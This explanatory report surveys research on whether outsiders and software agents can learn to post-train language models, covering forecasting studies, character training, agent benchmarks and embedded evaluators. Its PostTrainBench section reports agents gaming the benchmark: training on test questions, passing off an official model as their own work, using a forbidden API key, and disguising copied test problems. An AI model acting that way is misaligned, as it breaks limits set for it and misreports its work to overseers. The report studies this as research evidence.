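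The formula's probabilities are useful but not precise. Chen and colleagues measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always forecasting 22%, the true overall rate in the test, would score $0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.17$, and the formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities were poor, scoring 0.206.

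A successful forecast of multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to behavior in real conversations. Chen and colleagues used the formula's signals to remove suspect examples from a public set of chat data before training. Models trained on the filtered data gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but any benefit in long simulated conversations was too small to detect. A model could therefore reject the reply that applauds the risky investment and still encourage the café owner over a long chat.

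Other methods use the model's internal activity instead of a reading of the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one on three open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran each model over the candidate data before training on it and averaged the internal activity this produced. Then they added a multiple of that average, $k\,h$, to the model's activity while it answered test questions. If the data carries a hidden push toward some preference, the answers should shift toward it without any training.

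They applied this to data that had passed screening for any sign of the preference it would instil. A keyword search found nothing in it, and neither did GPT-4o. For the model Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named each favourite were:

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
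| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method got the first two roughly right. It badly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted that the preference for New York would rise, when it nearly vanished. Wang and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A forecaster must fix $k$ before seeing the outcome, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would do in practice.

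*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but tentative finding that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. Methods like these need access to the model's internals, which an outside body would have for open models. For most commercial models, only the developer has that access, but it could grant it to others without teaching them any tacit knowledge.

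### Judging which research idea will work

A post-trainer's skill may lie more in knowing which experiments are worth running than in predicting side effects. Researchers often call this judgment about experiments "taste", and several studies have compared experts' taste with that of language models.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 language-processing specialists descriptions of pairs of published methods and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, which came from fields such as reasoning and alignment, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be most accurate in each field raised this to 60.0%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and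 that could search older papers, scored 64.4%.

The specialists had an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. But a publication record doesn't show that someone has trained a frontier model, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each answer. The sample was also small, and the trained model's lead over the majority was seven pairs out of 45.

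Models without special training did no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 51% to 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result on a separate collection, where a small model trained on published results scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. So published results contain a good deal of information about what tends to work, but a forecaster may need to study thousands of examples to extract it. People say they acquire intuition in a similar way, except that the model learned from other people's results.

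*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used stronger experts and a more realistic task. Its 24 experts had directly relevant research experience and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Some may have helped to train frontier models, but having worked at these organisations doesn't establish that. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject.

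The experts then had up to 40 hours of computing on one processor to get the best possible score on a research problem. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code. Language models attempted the same eight problems under the same conditions, so the comparison measured judgement rather than programming. The problems included fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts, all of which are close to post-training.

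Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the best expert needed}}{\text{computing the model needed}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the score of the best human attempt at a problem with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments, so an expert working with a model might have done better than either alone.

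This is the strongest evidence so far that others can match the research judgement of people with recent experience at leading laboratories. But a frontier model may have learned some of that judgement from insiders, if its developer trained it on records of the company's own research. That might not matter much to an outside body, which could rent the model and gain the same advantage. It would matter if developers kept their best models to themselves.

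Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and training a model to be candid offers neither. A post-trainer who wants the café owner to get better advice has to decide what counts as better before she runs her first experiment, and a quick score might reward bluntness that users find useless.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked how much a forecaster gains from working closely on a problem. Six models each read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set. Separate copies of two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then attempted all 415 experiments. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and a short description of each experiment.

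Anything the models learned while searching the literature and designing the experiments didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. If the same were true of human researchers, a written plan would convey most of what its designer knew about the likely result. But no human experts took part, and the models made their forecasts before any experiment had run, so they had no practice running the experiments.

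### Passing on the records of past experiments

A practitioner who has seen hundreds of runs has learned from their results, many of them unpublished. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether such experience still helps when the forecaster reads it as text. They collected records of 2,653 experiments, each describing a change to a training or inference set-up and its effect on performance. They then had a language model rank new changes by how much it expected them to help, with and without access to the records.

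The measure is rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. Across five kinds of experiment, reading the records raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Two of the five were forms of post-training. The correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.70 for teaching a small model mathematics from a stronger model's answers, and from 0.48 to 0.62 for improving a model's programming by reinforcement learning. In the programming case, the predicting model had only 34 past experiments to read.

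Records mattered more than general ability. In one set of pretraining experiments, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest without them. Longer reasoning helped only a little. This suggests that an outsider who forecasts badly may lack data rather than some unteachable feel for the work.

The records can mislead someone who doesn't notice that the circumstances have changed. A simple statistical method predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other models. The change made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat already used a version of that algorithm. A language model that read the description of Nanochat's set-up predicted the loss almost exactly, without seeing any records. Here too, the judgement about whether an old lesson still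 applied came from written information.

An outside body couldn't easily produce such a collection itself, because the experiments behind it used about 172,000 processor-hours. A developer has similar records from its ordinary work, probably many more of them, and usually keeps them private. That would give it a large lead in forecasting, but the lead would shrink as soon as the developer shared the files. However, all of these records concern measurable performance, and nobody has yet shown that a similar archive would help outsiders predict a model's candour or how it behaves under pressure.

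### One forecast and a long series of decisions

Most research on predicting behaviour from training data covers supervised fine-tuning on small sets of examples. Commercial post-training combines several methods and uses far more data, and the GPT-4o update went wrong through a combination of changes that had each looked harmless. Someone who can't predict what 150 examples will do in isolation might still have a good sense of how a new reward signal will interact with an existing training recipe. But commercial post-training might also be harder to predict, even for experienced people, because they could misjudge the interactions as well as the individual changes.

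These tests also differ from post-trainers' usual work, which rarely depends on a single prediction. Post-trainers start a run, read some replies, notice that the model has become preachy, change the data and try again. An engineer whose first forecasts are only slightly better than chance could still reach a good model in five attempts where a newcomer needs thirty, if she is better at interpreting what went wrong. TasteVal measures something like this, but only over 40 hours of computing and with a clear target. Steering a model's character can take months, and the people doing it may revise their target along the way.

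If skill lies mostly in correcting mistakes, step 1 of the argument from know-how needs rewording. Setting a model's values well would depend more on good tests and enough attempts than on foresight. The developers' advantage would then depend on how many attempts they can afford and how quickly they learn from each one. Money can buy the attempts, but the ability to learn quickly from them might still be tacit.

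A direct test would need people who have post-trained frontier models, and nobody seems to have published such a test. If one group were right 65% of the time and the other 55%, each would have to make about 370 independent forecasts to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predictions by several people about the same data set are not fully independent, and Ye and colleagues had 168 predictions about 64 data sets.

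Developers could run a cheaper version themselves. Before each training run, the engineers would write down how they expected the model's behaviour to change, and a colleague who had read the files but never worked on post-training would do the same. After a year, the company would know whether its engineers predicted changes better than someone relying on the documents. It could publish the results as evidence of the engineers' advantage, but would have little reason to do so if the colleague had done just as well.

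## Whether outsiders and software agents can do post-training from public material

None of the laser builders whom Collins interviewed had built a working laser from documents alone, though they had plenty of documents. If several had succeeded that way, the natural conclusion would have been that the papers contained everything a competent physicist needed. The same reasoning applies to post-training. When people who have never met a method's originators reproduce its result from published text, code and data, the knowledge needed for that result must be explicit, at least for readers with their background.

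An outsider who succeeds at post-training may not have learned how from the public documents. Someone who tries two hundred variants and keeps the best may have rediscovered what the original developers knew, or may have succeeded without it. Such a success would still be evidence against the claim that no outside body can acquire the developers' advantage, but it wouldn't show that anyone had written the knowledge down. Failures are ambiguous too, because the outsider may have lacked enough computing power or time.

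### A published recipe for character

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released what they describe as the first open implementation of character training. Anthropic and OpenAI had said that they train for character but had not disclosed the full details, so the team built its own method from published techniques and couldn't compare it with the companies' methods. The co-authors included Nathan Lambert and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so the team was not made up entirely of outsiders, and unpublished experience may have influenced the design.

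The method starts with a "constitution", here a list of about ten first-person statements about how the assistant behaves. The team wrote eleven constitutions, each for a different persona, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a sycophantic and a deliberately malicious assistant. Two of the personas would probably treat the café owner quite differently. The "flourishing" assistant tells people hard truths, while the "loving" one validates their feelings and offers gentle, hopeful support.

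Next, a strong model, GLM-4.5-Air, reads the ten-sentence constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The smaller model that is to acquire the persona answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then trains the smaller model to favour the strong model's replies over its own. Finally, the newly trained model generates 10,000 replies to prompts about itself, such as a request for its own encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team fine-tunes it on all of this text, aiming to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

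Maiya and colleagues applied this to three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Meta, Alibaba and Google had already post-trained these models, so the recipe shows how to change an existing assistant, not how to make one from a base model.

Models' descriptions of their own personalities are unreliable, so the team measured their choices. A model received two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", picked one without saying which, and answered a user's question in that style. A second model guessed which trait it had picked. After 25,000 of these contests, each trait had an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. One short text had moved three companies' models towards much the same character.

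The team also told the models to drop any role-play and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the persona. The fine-tuned models stayed in character more reliably than models that were only given the constitution as an instruction. The last training step helped when the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 without that step and between 0.86 and 0.95 with it.

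These tests show that the models took on a recognisable manner, but none measured whether their advice improved. GLM-4.5-Air both wrote the winning replies and judged the trait contests, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the results circular. They also report that only the malicious persona notably reduced scores on five general benchmarks. But their figures show that after training on the constitution that values hard truths, Alibaba's model fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Meta's model fell by three points and Google's barely changed, so the effect may be peculiar to one model, but a persona that sounds candid is evidently not always more accurate.

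Lambert (2025) writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character on a model is easy, but making the data match one's intentions is hard. Data meant to produce one personality can easily go wrong in an unexpected way. The team revised its constitutions after testing early models, so the published versions partly reflect trial and error. A reader can use them without knowing which earlier wordings failed.

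### What an independent attempt reproduced

In *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, the blogger mo describes rebuilding the method on Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. The blogger worked from the paper, which came with public code, and doesn't mention any coaching from the team.

mo reproduced the paper's main result. After training on the sycophantic persona, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with users who claimed that the Earth was flat, and its ranking of traits changed considerably (the correlation with the old ranking was 0.42). mo then tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama, far larger than any model in the paper. The larger model praised the user's curiosity but still maintained that the Earth was round, and its ranking changed less (the correlation was 0.70). mo had a small budget and ran 2,000 trait contests for each model instead of 25,000, so the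 figures are rough.

mo got worse results after changing the recipe. Maiya and colleagues had suggested replacing preference optimisation with reinforcement learning. mo trained a reward model to prefer the strong model's replies to the weak one's, then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to score highly on it. The resulting model wrote short, repetitive replies, many of which began with the same words. A stronger penalty for drifting and a different starting model removed these quirks, but then the model didn't become sycophantic. mo concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the strong model's style instead of the intended character. As one remedy, mo proposed having a model read the constitution and judge pairs of replies directly, but couldn't afford to test this.

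That is roughly how Askell says Anthropic does it. So mo, an outsider with a modest budget, reproduced the published method, had trouble when changing it, and then arrived at a design close to one a leading developer had found useful. mo did this by running experiments and reading the replies, which is a kind of practice but didn't require a mentor or a job at a developer. Anyone who reads the blog post can now avoid the same mistake.

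### Copying behaviour without the know-how to change it

The second step of Open Character Training is a form of distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Over many prompts, the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's. The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which the teacher generates the example answers.

Training on a teacher model's answers doesn't reveal the teacher's data mix, its reward signals or the settings its developer chose. Many different training histories could have produced the same answers, so the copier can't infer those choices from the answers. This limits what a company gains from the shortcut that Schulman described to Patel.

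Suppose a public institute copies a model that gives a café owner good, plain advice, then finds that the copy is too blunt with people who are grieving. The institute can collect gentler replies and train on those. But it has no record of what the original developer tried and doesn't know whether the new gentleness will spread to conversations about business plans, so it has to run its own experiments. The copy may also have picked up unwanted habits, as OLMo 3 did when training on strong-and-weak pairs made it give in more often.

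Open Character Training gets around part of this problem. An outsider can change a model's behaviour by editing the constitution, having a teacher model reply in the character it describes, and training on those replies. This works only if the teacher can portray the new character. The teacher can turn ten sentences into thousands of consistent replies because of the post-training a company gave it, so the outsider still relies on some of that company's work.

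### Agents with one processor and ten hours

A software agent, here a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, is an unusual outsider because it has never worked beside a senior engineer. Its knowledge of post-training comes from its own training and from what it can look up.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. They received no starter code, data or suggested method. The study used four base models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and seven benchmarks: two in mathematics and one each in science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

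The overall score is a weighted average in which benchmark $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the $s_i$ are the scores of the developers' official post-trained models and of the base models. The benchmarks on which official post-training helped least therefore count most. With the published scores, competition mathematics and graduate-level science make up about 45% of the total weight, and creative writing about 9%.

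The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models. The base models scored 7.5%, largely because they often answered in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they reached 18.1%, so the best agent's ten hours of work added less than the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% suggests.

Agents beat the official models on some narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent only had to improve the model on that benchmark, whereas Google was building a general assistant.

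The agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions. One submitted an official post-trained model as its own work after its fine-tuning attempts failed. Another noted in its reasoning that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI key it had for evaluation, but did so after four and a half more hours of failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it made small changes to copied test problems that hid their source. Rank and colleagues gave the base model's score to any run that a judging model caught, but they accept that the judge may have missed some. An outsider who leaves the work to an agent therefore has to know enough to check how it got a good score.

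Later agents came much closer to the official models. These scores come from Rank and colleagues and from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduced a system of several cooperating agents:

| System | Language model behind it | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, no training | – | 7.5 |
| Base models with worked examples | – | 18.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
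| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| *TrainExplorer* | GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Official post-trained models | – | 51.1 |

The new system first searches a library of more than 300 published papers for methods that suit the task. It then changes one part of the training at a time to see which changes help. Without the literature search, its score on the smallest base model fell from 37.8% to 32.5%. This suggests that published papers contain usable know-how that the agent doesn't apply unless it is made to search for it. The system's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less impressive, because repeated runs of a single agent in the original study often varied by two or three points.

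### Experience written out as rules

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested codification more directly by turning the working habits of experienced engineers into rules and tools for an agent. The agent must check how the benchmark formats its questions before building training data, and try a small run before a large one. After each evaluation, it reads fifteen sampled answers and decides whether each main type of failure came from the data, the training or the answer template. These rules and tools raised the average PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9% with GPT-5.4, and from 12.1% to 19.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

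The package includes ready-made scripts as well as advice, so some of the benefit is convenience. The gain for GPT-5.4 is also small enough that a change of set-up could explain it, since Rank and colleagues measured about 20% for much the same agent without any rules. The larger gain for the weaker model is better evidence that written experience can make up for a lack of skill.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents doing post-training rarely changed their basic strategy, meaning the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of stages. Across 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, agents changed strategy from one training run to the next in 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. They mostly picked a familiar method at the start and spent the remaining hours adjusting details.

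They then gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment journal, a library of advice drawn from open-source training tools, and a second agent that reviewed its results. With these additions, Claude closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official one on three benchmarks, up from 48.6%. But it adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. In the programming task, the reviewer repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and Claude wrote the necessary script but never ran it. When a person told Claude midway to switch to a particular alternative, the final score rose by up to 17.4 points, while only asking it to reconsider changed nothing.

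The agents' failure to abandon an approach looks more like a fault in how they work than a sign that knowing when to do so is tacit. The person conveyed that knowledge in a single instruction, and Lim and colleagues chose when to switch and what to try instead after the original run had finished, which is easier than judging it at the time. A written procedure also helped elsewhere. *TrainExplorer* reports that its agents changed strategy between 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

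### Agents that correct alignment failures

Most of PostTrainBench measures skills. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests agents on a task much closer to training values. The researchers chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, social bias, privacy violations and power seeking, and asked agents to train each one out of a small open model. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

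For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the result where the others could see it. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or borrowed answers from a stronger model, so the agents couldn't simply distil a better-behaved one. On each benchmark $b$, their score was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

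$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

Raising a model's score from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method got no credit unless it improved every benchmark, because a geometric mean is zero if any of the shares is zero.

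For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failure in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations. Gains from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over, so people's choice of several different tests was important to the success.

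The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so some of their high scores will have been luck. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that people at leading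 laboratories might have had better ideas.

The team also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. The researchers' ideas may have contained little that the literature survey lacked, or the search may have been long enough that the starting point didn't matter. Under either explanation, agents could do this task without hints from specialists. The experiment doesn't show whether hints from someone who had post-trained a frontier model would have helped.

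In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This was the only one of these experiments to use a model of commercial quality. However, the agent had been optimising for that same audit, which inflates its score, and the early version had already received some alignment training from Anthropic.

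### How far this amounts to codification

The agents succeeded partly by reading and partly by trying many methods. An agent that tests 150 methods doesn't need to foresee which one will work, so its success doesn't prove that anyone has written that foresight down. It does suggest that good tests and enough attempts can replace much of the foresight that step 1 of the argument from know-how requires. An outside body interested only in the resulting model might not care whether it was relying on written knowledge or on repeated testing.

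Search needs something to measure, and in all of these experiments the measure already existed. Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy in which a model gave in to a user's belief on a question that had a correct answer. How blunt to be with the café owner has no correct answer, so an agent would optimise for whatever the tests rewarded, even if the people who wrote them had chosen badly.

The PostTrainBench results partly fit this pattern. *TrainExplorer*'s agents beat the official models on function calling, 92.0% to 85.0%, but scored only 34.7% on creative writing, compared with 70.2% for the official models. They also did much worse on competition mathematics (11.4% against 29.2%), which has exact answers, so vague targets can't fully explain the gaps.

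The remaining gap of 12 points on PostTrainBench could reflect craft, computing power or both. Companies use thousands of processor-hours for official post-training and aim for many abilities at once, while each agent had ten hours and one target. Most of the models were also small. An agent that can fix one behaviour in a 2-billion-parameter model hasn't shown that it would notice an interaction like the one behind the GPT-4o update.

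A skilled agent may also know things that no person can read. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper before each run explaining the method and the reasons for it, but those may not be the reasons the agent chose it. The rest of the agent's skill is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can translate into advice. That skill would still be tacit by the definitions used here, but it need not be scarce, because people can copy the numbers exactly. Step 3 of the argument, that tacit knowledge passes only through practice, would therefore be false for this kind of knowledge.

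Outsiders may not be able to get such a copy, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of many of the strongest agents but keep the models themselves. Renting an agent is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that running one of theirs cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. The best PostTrainBench score in the table came from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which has published the weights of other GLM models. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep running it whatever its developer later decides.

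## Ways to hand the knowledge to outside bodies

An outside body that rents a skilled agent can get post-training done without understanding it, but must then trust the agent's judgement and the company that supplies the agent. If the body wants to direct the work, it needs some of what developers know. There are five main ways to get that knowledge.

| Route | What it carries best | What it tends to lose | Main cost |
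|---|---|---|---|
| Written records | Withheld facts, and the effects of unnoticed habits if the files are complete | Which details matter | Developers' time and computing for extra runs |
| Rules drawn from experts' decisions | Habits that experts don't think to mention | Anything that left no trace in the recorded decisions | Experts' time and records of their work |
| Packaged tools | The results of skill, without the need to learn it | The reasons for the default settings | Building and updating the tool |
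| Visits, secondments and hiring | Demonstrations, and what each side takes for granted | Whatever the host keeps off limits | Scarce staff, security and trust |
| Own training runs | A feel for how choices change behaviour | The developer's unpublished results | Computing and a permanent team |

### Records that include the failures

A published recipe usually describes the training that worked. A more useful record would also give, for each run, what the team changed, what it expected, what happened and why it chose the next step. For example, an engineer might write that after the team added 2,000 training replies that open with the bad news, a café owner got franker advice but grieving users got colder replies, so the team cut the set to 800.

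Such a record would include ablations, which are runs with one ingredient removed. If a model loses its candour when developers leave out one set of examples, that set probably mattered. But removing one ingredient at a time can mislead, because two sets may have the same effect, so that leaving out either one changes nothing. Testing every combination of $n$ ingredients takes $2^n$ runs rather than $n$, which for ten ingredients means 1,024 runs rather than 10.

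Ablations on full-size models are expensive. The Olmo 3.1 reinforcement-learning run took roughly 150,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each repeat would cost about $300,000. Developers can run ablations on small models instead, but the results may not hold for large ones.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that people leave this kind of knowledge unrecorded because documenting it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. For example, researchers publish successful experiments but not failed ones. But the engineer who writes a record gets little of the benefit, so the record can be worth making for others even when it isn't for the engineer. A public body could pay for the records or require them.

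Developers have released parts of such a record. Kutasov and colleagues reported which of Anthropic's datasets had worked badly, and the Allen Institute publishes intermediate checkpoints. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers had kept while training a large base model, OPT-175B. It records crashes, restarts and changes of settings, but it covers only work done before any post-training, so it has little to do with values. No leading developer seems to have published a similar log of a commercial model's post-training.

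### Drawing rules out of experts' decisions

When experts can't explain their own decisions, an interviewer may be able to draw out their reasoning. Traditionally, the interviewer asks about particular judgements and presses whenever the expert skips a step. *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) used recorded conversations of this kind about creative writing. The interviewer decides when to stop, because experts tend to stop at whatever seems obvious to them. Each hour produced about 10 to 20 usable training examples, so the study's roughly 100 examples came from five to ten hours of conversation.

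After training on those examples, a small open model became somewhat more sensitive to the demands of a literary text, while its handling of factual text did not change significantly. The evidence is thin because it comes from 20 literary test items, the result is barely statistically significant, and the measure used the model's own probabilities instead of readers' opinions. Still, an outside body could afford to interview a few post-trainers this way if their employers let them talk.

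Software can study what experts did, without interviewing them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short exchanges between maths tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues could compare these steps with a three-step guide that an earlier team had produced by interviewing four expert tutors.

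They tested the guides on 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for care. The gap is the number of points by which novices scored below experts on average:

| Guidance given to the novices | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
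| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Only the last guide, the unlimited one, clearly beat the interview guide. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit its guide into three steps, so some of it may come from having a fuller guide. The unlimited guide and the interview guide did not differ measurably on usefulness. Most of the gain was in care, probably because GPT-4o had included separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the interview guide offered encouragement only as one option in a long list. Anyone could have written those two steps, so the experts may just not have thought to stress them.

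The same rules would be risky in post-training. A model that opened every reply by praising the café owner's effort and closed by encouraging her would probably score well for care, but it would resemble the flattering GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The scoring may favour this style, because replies that GPT-4o wrote with its own guide outscored those of the expert teachers. Cho and colleagues compared the scores with experienced tutors' ratings and repeated the scoring with other models, but did not measure whether pupils learned more.

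Nobody seems to have tried this on post-trainers. It would require records of their decisions, such as which data mixes they rejected and which model replies they read before rejecting them, and developers hold those records.

### Turning public statements into training

Packaged tools let outsiders change a model's values without learning how the training works. Maiya and colleagues' public code already allows this on a small scale, since a user can edit a ten-sentence constitution and run the rest of the code unchanged. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known attempt to connect such a tool to a wider public.

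They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, what rules an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support across the two opinion groups that Polis identified, and merged similar ideas. They then rewrote the statements as instructions for comparing replies, in the form "Choose the response that...".

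Anthropic trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The organisers kept control of many choices that affected the result. They wrote the first statements that participants saw and set the rule for what counted as broad support. Anthropic's staff chose the base model, the training prompts, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the tests.

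Even merging duplicates can change a model's values. In the original version of this training method, the computer picks one principle at random for each comparison of two replies. If $m$ of $N$ principles express the same idea, that idea guides $m/N$ of the comparisons. Suppose six of 60 statements ask for candour. They guide 10% of comparisons if they are left separate, but only one in 55, or 1.8%, if they are merged into one. Someone has to decide whether the repetition shows how much people care about candour or only how often they said the same thing, because the participants' votes don't settle that.

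In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model replies to sensitive questions, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some passages where the two differed. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt. The participants could influence how the company stated its values but had no control over training.

### What outsiders have seen inside the companies

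Outside bodies can acquire the skill most directly by hiring people who have it. The UK government's AI Security Institute appointed as its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI on some of the first experiments in training language models from human preferences. A recruit like him brings judgement that isn't written down, but he can't bring his former employer's confidential records, and his experience starts to go out of date when he leaves.

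Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid the second problem by working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Before that, outsiders had mostly tested models or read reports. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

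According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

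METR is the only group with this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle one get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

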